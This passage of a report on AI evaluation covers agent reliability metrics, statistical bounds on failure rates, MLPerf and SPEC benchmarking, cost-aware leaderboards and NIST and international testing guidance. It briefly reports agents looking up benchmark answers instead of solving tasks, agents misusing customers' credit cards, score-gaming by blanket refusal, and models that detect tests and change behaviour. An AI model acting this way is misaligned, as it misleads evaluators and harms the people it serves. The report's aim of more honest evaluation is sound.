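Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are very few. Allowing for rounding, the accuracy and compliance figures in the table are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs of each airline task, not the five in the protocol. If there were three runs, the rise in outcome consistency from 0.76 to 0.83 means that the agent got the same result every time on 21 tasks instead of 19. Chance could easily produce a change of two tasks, or conceal a larger improvement. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence because it is based on 165 tasks.

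While auditing their GAIA software, the researchers found that agents could read a file containing the correct answer, learn the benchmark's name from file paths, and visit websites that hosted the answers. They fixed all three problems for the final version, and the general trend remained. They also used only one harness for each benchmark, and a different one might change which agents look reliable. They used GPT-4o, by then an old model, both to write the paraphrases and to judge the violations.

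The choice of measures also affects how fast reliability appears to improve. Robustness was already close to its maximum for the oldest models, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.98 on robustness in the airline tasks, partly because it solved only a fifth of them and so had little accuracy to lose. Weighting the three dimensions equally therefore makes progress look slower than averaging only consistency and predictability would. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are subjective, and say they fixed their list of measures before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it.

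It is also hard to compare how fast accuracy and reliability improved, because their scales mean different things. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 59 points and reliability by 0.19, but reliability started much closer to a perfect score because an agent can be rated highly reliable while failing nearly every task. The error rate fell by about three-quarters and the gap to perfect reliability by about three-fifths, so reliability lagged only slightly in this comparison of two models. The evidence for a lag is stronger on GAIA, where an agent with 25.7% accuracy and one with 76.2% both have an overall reliability score of 0.82.

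Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give another reason for caution in *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study. They think raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as raising it from 90% to 99%, so they don't expect agents to reach 100% in about three years, as a straight-line projection would suggest. They offer this as a judgement and have no data to settle it.

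### Whether more capable models will simply be reliable

A model that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Separate measures of reliability might therefore become redundant as models improve. This is partly true well before models are perfect, because an agent with average accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Predictability also rises with accuracy. An agent that always states its true average success rate scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right nine times in ten, although its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

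Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found some support for the objection that more accurate agents are also more reliable. They ran five agents five more times each on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun the code behind published research, and the more accurate agents were also more consistent. This is modest evidence, because there were only five agents and an average pass rate of 93% forces consistency to be fairly high. Despite that pass rate, the agents reported an average confidence of only 32%, and none of them could identify its own failures better than chance.

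Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would be reliable, but argue that today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that evaluators keep writing harder ones. At the same accuracy, an agent that fails on a known set of tasks is easier to manage than one that could fail on any task. In their blog post, they estimate that reliability would stop being an issue for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

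Accuracy under ideal conditions may be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared tasks with and without added hazards in the agent's surroundings. The five models that did best without hazards fell from 92.9% to 46.3% with them, and the rankings changed. GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth to first, while Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from a tie for third to eighth.

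Yet most of that loss came from tasks that a model could no longer solve in any of its attempts, rather than from erratic behaviour. These tasks outnumbered the ones that a model still solved sometimes for all 13 models with four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the tasks in a single attempt without hazards, but only 44% with them, even when one success in four attempts was enough. More capable models could fix much of this, as the objection predicts, but the ordinary benchmark score was not a good measure of the capability they needed.

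How much reliability matters depends on who checks the work. An assistant that drafts code can be useful at 90% accuracy if a programmer reads each draft before using it. The same accuracy may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds unsupervised. Consistency can also be a flaw, as in a brainstorming tool that suggests the same list of ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues advise leaving out measures that conflict with a system's purpose.

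### Chasing reliability scores

Developers can chase these measures as they chase accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a developer who raises the scores without fixing the underlying faults could create a false sense of security. An agent trained to report its average success rate as its confidence on every task would be well calibrated, but users could not tell which of its answers were more likely to be right. An agent that refused every refund request would rarely break a rule about refunds. Training an agent on rewordings from the same language model that the evaluator uses would raise its robustness score but might do little to help it handle the way real customers write.

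Pass^k is harder to raise by such tricks, because the agent still has to succeed. But an agent that had memorised the answers to a public benchmark would pass every time, so contamination can make it look both accurate and dependable. Publishing accuracy beside the reliability measures, as the researchers recommend, at least shows when an agent is consistent because it fails every time.

### What a clean record can prove

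Rabanser and colleagues describe these scores as working measures. None of them is a failure rate, and the researchers don't claim that 0.89 is the probability of running for a given period without a failure. A company that needs such a probability has to count failures over many trials, and it needs a very large number of trials if failures are rare.

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

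(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the record can rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | above about 3% |
| 500 | above about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | above about 0.1% |
| 300,000 | above about 1 in 100,000 |

A perfect score on a benchmark of 500 tasks is therefore compatible with a failure in every 170 or so uses. On CORE-Bench, one agent solved all 39 tasks, and Nadgir and colleagues give a 95% interval for its accuracy that runs from 91% to 100%. (Theirs is a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider than the rule gives.)

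Safety engineers often work with much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, a level in an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Supporting that claim by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours of failure-free testing to support.

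A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 474,000 trials to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000. Less demanding claims need a manageable number of trials. The bakery that wanted at most one bad order in 2,000 could support its claim with 6,000 correct orders in a row. Its logs of 40,000 orders would also be enough if they contained no more than 12 bad ones.

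Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for testing new ones. If one customer request in 1,000 is of a kind that the agent always gets wrong, a random sample of 500 requests has about a 61% chance of containing none of that kind. With such a sample, an evaluator could run each task 600 times, see no failures in 300,000 trials, and still miss a failure rate 100 times higher than the one those trials seemed to support. The trials have to be independent draws from the requests that customers make.

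Adding a second agent to check the first doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If each misses one error in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied. If the checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the agent it checks, the pair will still miss one error in 100.

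Records of use can supply far more trials than a benchmark, but only if they count successes as well as failures. Pan and colleagues complain that incident reports seldom record how many tasks a system attempted, so ten reported failures might come from 1,000 tasks or from ten million. For severe failures that are too rare to wait for, they suggest accelerated testing, in which engineers use hostile inputs, injected errors or heavy loads. This finds weaknesses sooner, but estimating the failure rate in ordinary use from the rate under stress requires assumptions about how often such conditions arise.

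## Testing under the limits of real use

An AI system can be accurate and dependable but still too slow or too expensive for the people who want it. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, so buyers discover these problems later. An evaluator can instead set limits on time and cost as part of the test and compare only the systems that stay within them.

### The best system within the limits

Written as a formula, the buyer's choice is to

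maximise Q subject to T ≤ T*, C ≤ C*, M ≤ M*, E ≤ E*

where Q is the quality of the work, T is the response time, C is the cost per task, M is the memory the system needs and E is the energy it uses per task. The starred values are the buyer's limits. A buyer who has no limit on one of these simply leaves it out.

Suppose the bakery chain wants an assistant to take orders by phone, and callers hang up if they wait much more than two seconds for a reply. The chain requires 95% of replies to arrive within two seconds and each order to cost at most 2 cents. It tests three assistants, with these invented results:

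| Assistant | Correct orders | Time within which 95% of replies arrive | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 6.5 seconds | 1.8 cents |
| B | 91% | 1.6 seconds | 1.2 cents |
| C | 86% | 0.7 seconds | 0.3 cents |

Assistant A would top an accuracy leaderboard, but it exceeds the time limit, so the chain should buy B. No time limit applies to orders that arrive by email overnight, so A is the best choice for those.

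Combining accuracy and speed into one score can hide this. If the evaluator subtracts half a point for each second of delay, A scores 90.75 and B scores 90.2, so the chain would buy A even though callers hang up on it. Strict limits have a drawback too, because they reject a system that takes 2.1 seconds just as they reject one that takes an hour. If the evaluator publishes the measurements with the pass or fail result, buyers with slightly different needs can apply their own limits.

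Accuracy and response time also have to come from the same runs. Many models answer more accurately when they reason for longer, so a developer could otherwise report a model's accuracy at a high reasoning setting and its speed at a low one, even though no customer could get both at once.

### What processor makers learned

The computer industry had to agree on fair comparisons in the 1980s, after Dhrystone and similar short programs had tempted chip makers to design for the test. Church and Alonso recount John Mashey's story that the successor benchmark, SPEC, began in a Silicon Valley bar whose owner challenged engineers to give him something better. The engineers found that their companies were already testing chips with many of the same real programs, such as the GCC compiler, but with different inputs, so they agreed to use the same inputs.

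SPEC's 1992 suite included a spreadsheet and the 87,800-line GCC, which had to compile 76 source files. A chip maker could still tune its products for these programs, but a change that speeds up a large compiler is more likely to help customers than one that speeds up Dhrystone. SPEC also removed programs that had become too easy or that encouraged pointless tuning.

SPEC reports how many times faster a computer is than a fixed baseline, a VAX 11/780 from 1978, and averages the ratios over all the programs with a geometric mean:

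GM = (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n)

where rᵢ is the speed-up on program i. The reason for not using an ordinary average shows up with two invented computers. X runs one program twice as fast as Y and another half as fast. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so X seems 25% faster than Y. But measured against X, Y's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so Y also seems 25% faster than X. The geometric mean is 1 either way, and it gives the same comparison whatever baseline the tester picks. It doesn't tell a customer who runs only the first program to buy X, though, and Church and Alonso advise looking closely at any comparison in which the tasks disagree.

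One proposal is to score language models relative to human performance. On SuperGLUE, an older set of language tasks, the geometric mean of these scores put three leading models slightly ahead of people, at 1.01 or 1.02, where 1 equals human performance. Without one outlying result, all three fell to 0.98.

Competitors ran SPEC together. When a journalist asked Mashey whether they could be trusted to do so, he replied that nobody is better than a competitor at stopping other competitors from cheating.

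SPEC could assume that processors gave correct output and compare only their times, because a chip that gets sums wrong is useless at any speed. AI systems are harder to compare in this respect because they make mistakes at different rates, and their makers can often gain speed by accepting a few more.

### How MLPerf Inference fixes quality and delay

MLPerf Inference, run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems run trained models. Its users are choosing hardware and software rather than models, so it sets a minimum quality and compares the speeds of systems that meet it. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which more than 200 engineers from over 30 organisations developed.

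The organisers first choose a task, a dataset, a reference model and a quality target. In the first round, most systems had to stay within 1% of the reference model's accuracy. The reference model for sorting photographs was right 76.46% of the time, so a participant's version had to reach 75.70%. Without that minimum, a participant could speed up the model by using less precise arithmetic and let its accuracy fall. Reddi and colleagues note that giving up 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for finding cat photos but risky for detecting pedestrians.

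They then define how requests arrive, since a computer that is efficient with a large batch may be slow with one request at a time. A survey of customers and vendors led to four usage scenarios, defined in 2019 as follows:

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Result reported | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the last has finished | Time within which 90% finish | Typing suggestions on a phone |
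| Multistream | Several inputs together at a fixed interval | Number of streams handled on time | Driver assistance with several cameras |
| Server | At random moments | Requests per second within a delay limit | A translation website |
| Offline | All at once | Inputs processed per second | Sorting a photo album |

Delay limits apply where someone is waiting for a response. In the 2019 server scenario, the heavier image classifier had 15 milliseconds to respond and the translator had 250. No more than 1% of image requests, or 3% of translation requests, could take longer. Language models that write their answers one token (a short piece of text) at a time need two limits, one for the first token and one for each later token. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* lists these limits for Llama 2 70B in 2024 as two seconds and 200 milliseconds.

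Checking that only 1% of requests are late takes a large sample. Reddi and colleagues use the formula

n = z² · p(1 − p)/m²

where p is the share of requests that must arrive on time, m is the margin of error and z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. They set m to one-twentieth of the permitted share of late requests. For p = 0.99, that makes m equal to 0.0005 and n equal to 262,742, which they round up to 270,336. Participants in the server scenario had to run the test five times and report the worst result.

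The rules also allow participants to rearrange data, use less precise numbers and rewrite the model in mathematically equivalent ways. Participants may not retrain the model, remove parts of it or exploit features of the test, for instance by using the known starting number that produces its "random" request times.

In 2019 the rules also banned storing answers for reuse, though Google Translate does this for common phrases such as "I love you". The test datasets were small enough for a large system to store in full, so the organisers gave up some realism to keep the comparison fair. These rules govern the "closed" division, which is meant for comparing systems. In the "open" division, participants may retrain or replace the model, and their results are generally not comparable.

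A program supplied by the organisers sends the requests and times the replies. Participants then upload their code, system details and logs to a public repository for peer review. A speed run doesn't normally record the answers, so one validation test checks that a system still answers properly while being timed. Of the 600 or so results submitted to the first round, 595 passed. Some errors still surface later, and MLCommons keeps a public log of results it has corrected or withdrawn, according to its *Benchmark Suite Results*.

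This makes comparisons of speed on a fixed task trustworthy. They don't show whether the reference model is good enough for a particular customer, because the quality target only requires a system to nearly match that model on that dataset.

### The current round and the agent tests

MLCommons published the current round, version 6.1, on 16 September 2026, with results from a record 30 organisations. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), the round added a coding-agent test for small local machines and a test of question answering over a collection of documents. The document test times a whole chain of models. One turns the question into a form the computer can search with, another ranks the passages found, and a language model writes the answer. Timing only the language model would miss any delay in the earlier steps.

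The round doesn't report prices, so a buyer has to work out the cost per answer from suppliers' quotes. Participants also tune their systems carefully for the test, and an ordinary cloud server may be much slower.

MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons benchmark, tests systems through the same kind of connection that customers' software uses. Its agent tasks contain more than 900 multi-step sessions, according to Workato, a company that contributed some of them. Workato also says that accuracy checks at three levels stop a system from winning by cutting its answers short.

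NVIDIA (2026) used the first version's results, published in November, to compare two of its own systems. It required each to produce at least 50 tokens per second for every user. The figures below are for the Kimi K3 model, and the second-to-last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| Measure | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
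| Tokens per second in total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Operating power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Time within which 90% of replies begin | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

With this limit, the newer system does about 11 times as much work per kilowatt. But the last row shows how much this conclusion depends on the limit the tester picks. If replies had to begin within three seconds, the newer system's run would not qualify, though the same machine might qualify with fewer users. The older system ran faster than the limit required, so it could perhaps have served more users within it. MLCommons had not yet verified the newer system's results.

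NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a throughput improvement of up to 3.7 times for the same two products on version 6.1 of MLPerf Inference. The two figures measure different things under different conditions, and neither is *the* speed-up a customer would get.

### What an agent costs to run

MLPerf holds quality roughly constant, but a company choosing an agent has to weigh quality against cost. An agent can call a model hundreds of times on one task, and the agent's developer can often raise its accuracy just by paying for more calls.

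In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared elaborate coding agents with very simple alternatives on the HumanEval programming tasks. One alternative called the model again whenever its program failed the example tests, raising the temperature a little each time. It was about as accurate as the elaborate agents, one of which, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much. A table showing only accuracy would have misleadingly suggested that the complicated designs produced the good results.

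Their remedy was to plot accuracy against cost. An agent is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A buyer with a budget of 10 cents per task can rule out the agents that cost more and pick the most accurate of the rest, which is the constrained choice from the bakery example. Prices change, so they also recommended publishing the number of tokens each agent used, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

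That paper led to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues presented in 2025. HAL runs many agents on many benchmarks with a single harness, which spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines and records cost alongside accuracy. In the first study, the researchers tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each.

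In most of the comparisons, setting a model to reason harder did not improve its accuracy, but the extra tokens still added to the cost. The most expensive models were also often off the cost-accuracy frontier, because a cheaper model did as well or nearly as well.

The researchers also had language models search the agents' records for odd behaviour. They found two problems that a success rate would not have revealed. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on the Hugging Face website instead of solving the task, and others had misused customers' credit cards while booking flights.

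The models in that study are now more than a year old, so its rankings are of little use to a buyer today. The finding about reasoning may also be different for newer models. The case for reporting how much computing went into a score still holds, because the score is hard to interpret without that information.

### Noise, microphones and field conditions

A test can set strict limits on time and cost and still use cleaner inputs than real users provide. Wadhwani AI, which deploys AI in public health, describes such a case from India. *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (Pant, Shah and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that screen people for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, by analysing their speech and coughs.

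The field sites had background noise, microphones of varying quality, speakers of several languages, and different recording conditions. The models' scores stayed stable in controlled tests, but the reliability of their predictions and their ease of use were more sensitive to these conditions. How operators worked and limits in the local infrastructure also mattered. Pant and colleagues name unreliable internet connections as a general problem for such systems, though not specifically in this case.

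This short testimony from people close to the work is useful for identifying what a laboratory test missed. But it doesn't include the number of patients, error rates or a comparison between sites, so it can't show how much accuracy the systems lost or which condition reduced it most. The condition matters because a poor microphone and a noisy room would need different fixes.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect. Researchers could record the same patients in a quiet room with a good microphone and at an ordinary clinic with a cheap phone, then compare the system's predictions from both recordings with a clinical diagnosis. If the system missed more cases in the clinic recordings, they could vary the phone and the noise separately to find out which caused the extra misses.

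Pant and colleagues propose that developers publish separate results for reference, stressed and severe conditions. For a speech system, the report would also include the worst result for any group of users, the cheapest device tested and the quality of the network. Averaging the three sets of results would hide much of this. The rewording and fault tests described earlier follow the same principle, but here the evaluator chooses disturbances that occur where the system will be used.

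They also want tests of the whole system, because people never use a model on its own. In an image-screening service, software may first reject blurred photographs, and a referral rule then decides who should see a doctor. If the software rejects a third of the photographs, the model's accuracy on the rest is a poor guide to how many patients the service can help. In another of their examples, a system predicts health risks well from past records but does worse in use because clinics upload their data late.

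### Whether users would accept the work

Even if the inputs are realistic, the scorer may accept work that users would reject. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this for coding agents in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers (programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI agents.

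Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's unit tests. On average, the agents' benchmark scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the share of patches that maintainers would have merged.

Maintainers disagree with one another, so they would reject some code whoever wrote it. To allow for this, METR mixed in the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only about two-thirds of those, and METR adjusted the agents' results accordingly.

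The comparison still puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they got only one try, while a human contributor can read a maintainer's comments and improve the patch. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The result shows that passing the tests is a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval, but it doesn't prove that the agents couldn't write acceptable code.

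In a smaller study in 2025, METR had estimated how much work such patches still needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the unit tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of the patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge. They lacked things such as documentation or adequate tests of their own, and fixing them would have taken a programmer 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time needed for the whole task. The agent therefore saved time even though it didn't finish the job, and a company deciding whether to use it would learn more from the minutes saved than from the 38% pass rate or the zero acceptance rate.

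### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo bases its claim about the safety of its driverless cars on real use. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The claim specifies the kind of failure (a crash that injures someone), the amount of driving and the standard of comparison, so readers at least know which assumptions to question. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and "comparable" leaves room for judgement, because the figures for human drivers have to come from similar roads and count minor injuries in the same way.

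In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips across the country. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

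The incident doesn't contradict the 82% figure. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these failures would not have counted as injury crashes even if they had happened before June. A regulator who wants to know whether the cars obey road closures has to count how often they fail to do so and divide by the number of closures they encounter.

Miles driven on one kind of road are also weak evidence of how safely a car drives on another. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. Even on freeways, a car could drive millions of miles without meeting a closure like this one. California restricted the cars on freeways but not in cities, which fits this evidence better than a single verdict on whether they are safe would.

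### When users have different limits

A test with fixed limits on response time, memory and price may suit very few users, because their needs differ. A hospital may accept a ten-second wait for a more accurate answer, but a telephone service could not. A laboratory with its own computers may care about memory but not about the price per request.

Limits also go out of date. In 2024, MLCommons allowed 200 milliseconds per token for Llama 2, or five tokens per second. For its comparison in November 2026, NVIDIA set the minimum at 50 tokens per second. The models change quickly too. Workato describes the agent tasks in MLPerf Endpoints as running on Kimi K2.6, but NVIDIA's results are for Kimi K3.

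An organiser can deal with much of this by reporting results for a few named scenarios, such as "phone orders, reply within two seconds" and "overnight orders, lowest cost". Buyers can then look up the scenario closest to their own. MLPerf has four scenarios for different patterns of requests, and Pant and colleagues propose three conditions for difficult surroundings. MLPerf Endpoints also publishes whole curves, which show how much a system's total output falls as each user's replies get faster. MLCommons (2026) accepts new results continuously and keeps reviewing which models to add, so updates don't have to wait for the next annual or half-yearly round.

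More scenarios also give vendors more results to choose from. After MLPerf Inference 6.0 appeared in April 2026, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all claimed top places. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found their results only partly comparable, because the companies used different models, scenarios and system sizes, and each emphasised the numbers that suited it. Even if every result is accurate, a buyer might find no scenario in which all three competed.

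SPEC avoided this by requiring participants to run every program in the suite. Reddi and colleagues decided against such a rule for MLPerf because many AI chips are specialised, and a chip built for cameras should not have to run a German translation test. A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit by requiring anyone who enters one scenario for a given use, such as answering customers' questions, to enter all the scenarios for that use.

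## Shared rules for running and reporting tests

MLPerf's participants run their tests under common rules and let rivals check the results. Tests of what models can do have no similar system. Each developer chooses its own benchmarks, settings and way of reporting, which makes the results hard for buyers to compare. Several organisations are trying to change this with shared software, written guidance, result formats and formal standards. Nearly all of these are voluntary.

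### What benchmark builders leave out

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for foundation models, against 46 criteria. The criteria came from earlier research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. Some concern design, such as whether the builders define the ability they want to measure. Others are practical, such as whether the evaluation code works and whether users have somewhere to report errors. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it and 0 otherwise.

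The benchmarks scored lowest on implementation, meaning the code and tools that other people need to run the test. They averaged 6.2 points there, compared with about 10 for design, documentation and maintenance. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the builders had neither run the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Only three benchmarks had an easy-to-run script for reproducing all of the original results. Another four had one for some of the results, and 17 had none.

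MMLU got the lowest overall score, at 5.5 points, while GPQA got 11.0. Developers still reported results on both when they launched new models, without mentioning the difference in quality.

The scores measure how carefully builders documented and packaged their benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues did not try to judge whether the questions measure the right thing, which they thought would take experts in each subject. They also weighted all the criteria equally, so helpful comments in the code count as much as a definition of the ability being tested. A builder could therefore raise a benchmark's score by meeting the easy criteria first. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the benchmark would still improve.

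Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmarks represent the abilities they are named after. They used keywords, a language model and then human reviewers to narrow 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored the ability in question. About 78% of the papers defined the ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as often happens with concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

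Some of these judgements are debatable. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the share of contested definitions is approximate. The 16% is probably more reliable, because reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether a paper contains an error bar.

### Shared software

Evaluators can question models in the same way by running the same code with the same settings. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains free software for this called the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Each benchmark in the harness has a file that sets the prompt, the number of solved examples and the scoring rule, so evaluators can name the file and its version instead of describing every choice. Hugging Face used the harness to run its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of open models before the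 company retired it in 2025.

Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) also standardised which tests each model took. Its researchers found in 2022 that developers had tested the average model on only about 18% of HELM's core scenarios, so many pairs of models had few tests in common. The researchers raised the share to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. They reported seven kinds of result, including accuracy, calibration, robustness and efficiency.

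Common software makes results comparable only among people who use the same package. In 2023 Hugging Face compared three implementations of MMLU and found that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 64% with HELM's version and about 49% with the version EleutherAI had at the time. The questions were the same, but HELM checked which answer letter the model produced, while EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities the model gave to the full answers.

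The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a newer framework, Inspect, in 2024. It is free, and evaluators can use it to give an agent tools and a sandbox as well as to question a model. Epoch AI uses it for its own tests. In July 2026, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommended Inspect and Moonshot, a similar package from Singapore. Evaluators who use such packages are less likely to introduce errors of their own, and other people can repeat their work more easily.

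Both packages come with many benchmarks, which saves time but may give weak benchmarks undeserved credibility. Reuel and colleagues objected that Inspect included both MMLU and GPQA despite their difference in quality. Users can also change the prompt, the temperature and many other settings, so an evaluator who reports only that a test ran "in Inspect" leaves most of the important choices unstated.

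### Written guidance from NIST and its partners

NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on how to make those choices, on 30 January 2026, and presents it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI, part of NIST, wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. NIST invited comments until 31 March and does not appear to have issued a final version, which would be voluntary to follow, by early December.

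The draft covers the stages of a test in order. Evaluators first decide what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that suit that purpose, then design, run and debug the test, and finally analyse and report the results. For the last stage, NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results on individual questions as well as averages. It describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. CAISI covers the statistics in more detail in a separate report, NIST AI 800-3.

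The international network, known as NAAIMES, based its guidance on this draft. The network's members are government bodies from nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Union. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the July document is the network's first completed guidance. It is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments.

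NAAIMES distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how an evaluator scores them. Every model in a comparison should be scored the same way. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. If the bakery chain already has a fixed prompt for its ordering software and wants to know which model works best with it, it should give every model that prompt. If it is willing to rewrite the prompt for whichever model it buys, it should tune the prompt for each model before comparing them.

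Tuning makes it easy to fit the prompt to the test questions by accident. NAAIMES recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts. Evaluators look closely at two to five questions to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score, without looking at them until tuning is finished. NAAIMES calls failing to keep tuning data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

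On a small benchmark, this rule makes the final score much less precise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so an evaluator who kept a quarter of them for the final score would have about 50. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error would rise from about 2.8 points to 5.7. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions for tuning usually matters more than the proportion. If 30 questions are enough to settle on a prompt, the evaluator can keep the other 168 for the score.

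NAAIMES also asks evaluators to save complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, hosting company, code version and all settings. If a language model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades. Evaluators should look for and report signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, because it may then not behave as it would with real users. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it.

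The guidance covers only part of what a buyer needs to know about reliability. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. It also doesn't cover how to build a benchmark or interpret the results. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft and the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. AISI says the network will focus particularly on agents next. In February, AISI had reported agreement that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but said the best way to do so was still an open question.

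### Princeton's request for repeated runs

Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that its draft should treat reliability as a separate purpose of testing. The draft concentrates on capability, although NIST's AI Risk Management Framework makes validity and reliability the foundation of trustworthy AI. The researchers want evaluators to use the repeated runs, altered conditions and confidence ratings from their own study, and to publish reliability scores alongside accuracy.

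NIST's draft discusses the number of attempts per question, but mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That suits an evaluator who wants a precise average. With 500 attempts to spend, the best way to estimate average accuracy is to try 500 different tasks once each. Running 100 tasks five times each gives a less precise average but shows whether the agent gets the same result on repeated attempts. An evaluator who follows the usual statistical advice could therefore choose a design that does not measure consistency. NAAIMES also recommends several attempts per question, as the budget allows, but its purpose is to reduce uncertainty.

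The main difficulty with the Princeton proposal is its cost. Attempts in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first study cost about $2 on average. At that rate, running the 165 GAIA tasks once would cost $330, and running them five times would cost $1,650. Adding five reworded versions of every task, run once each, would bring the total to $3,300. An evaluator could save money by running every task once and a random 40 of them four more times, for a total of $650. This would give only a rough estimate of consistency, which can't be estimated at all from a single run.

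The researchers support their request with their preliminary finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. Even without that finding, a buyer would need repeated runs to tell an agent that consistently fails certain tasks from one that fails unpredictably.

They also want evaluators to state whether a result supports using an agent with or without a person checking its work. NIST could add this to its guidance with almost no extra work for evaluators, who would add a sentence to the report and run no extra tests.

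### Records and audit trails

Even a well-run test is hard to use if the published record is incomplete. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute and published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), says evaluators should at least explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits of the results. They should also disclose conflicts of interest, such as a business relationship with the model's developer, and give a confidence interval for nearly every score.

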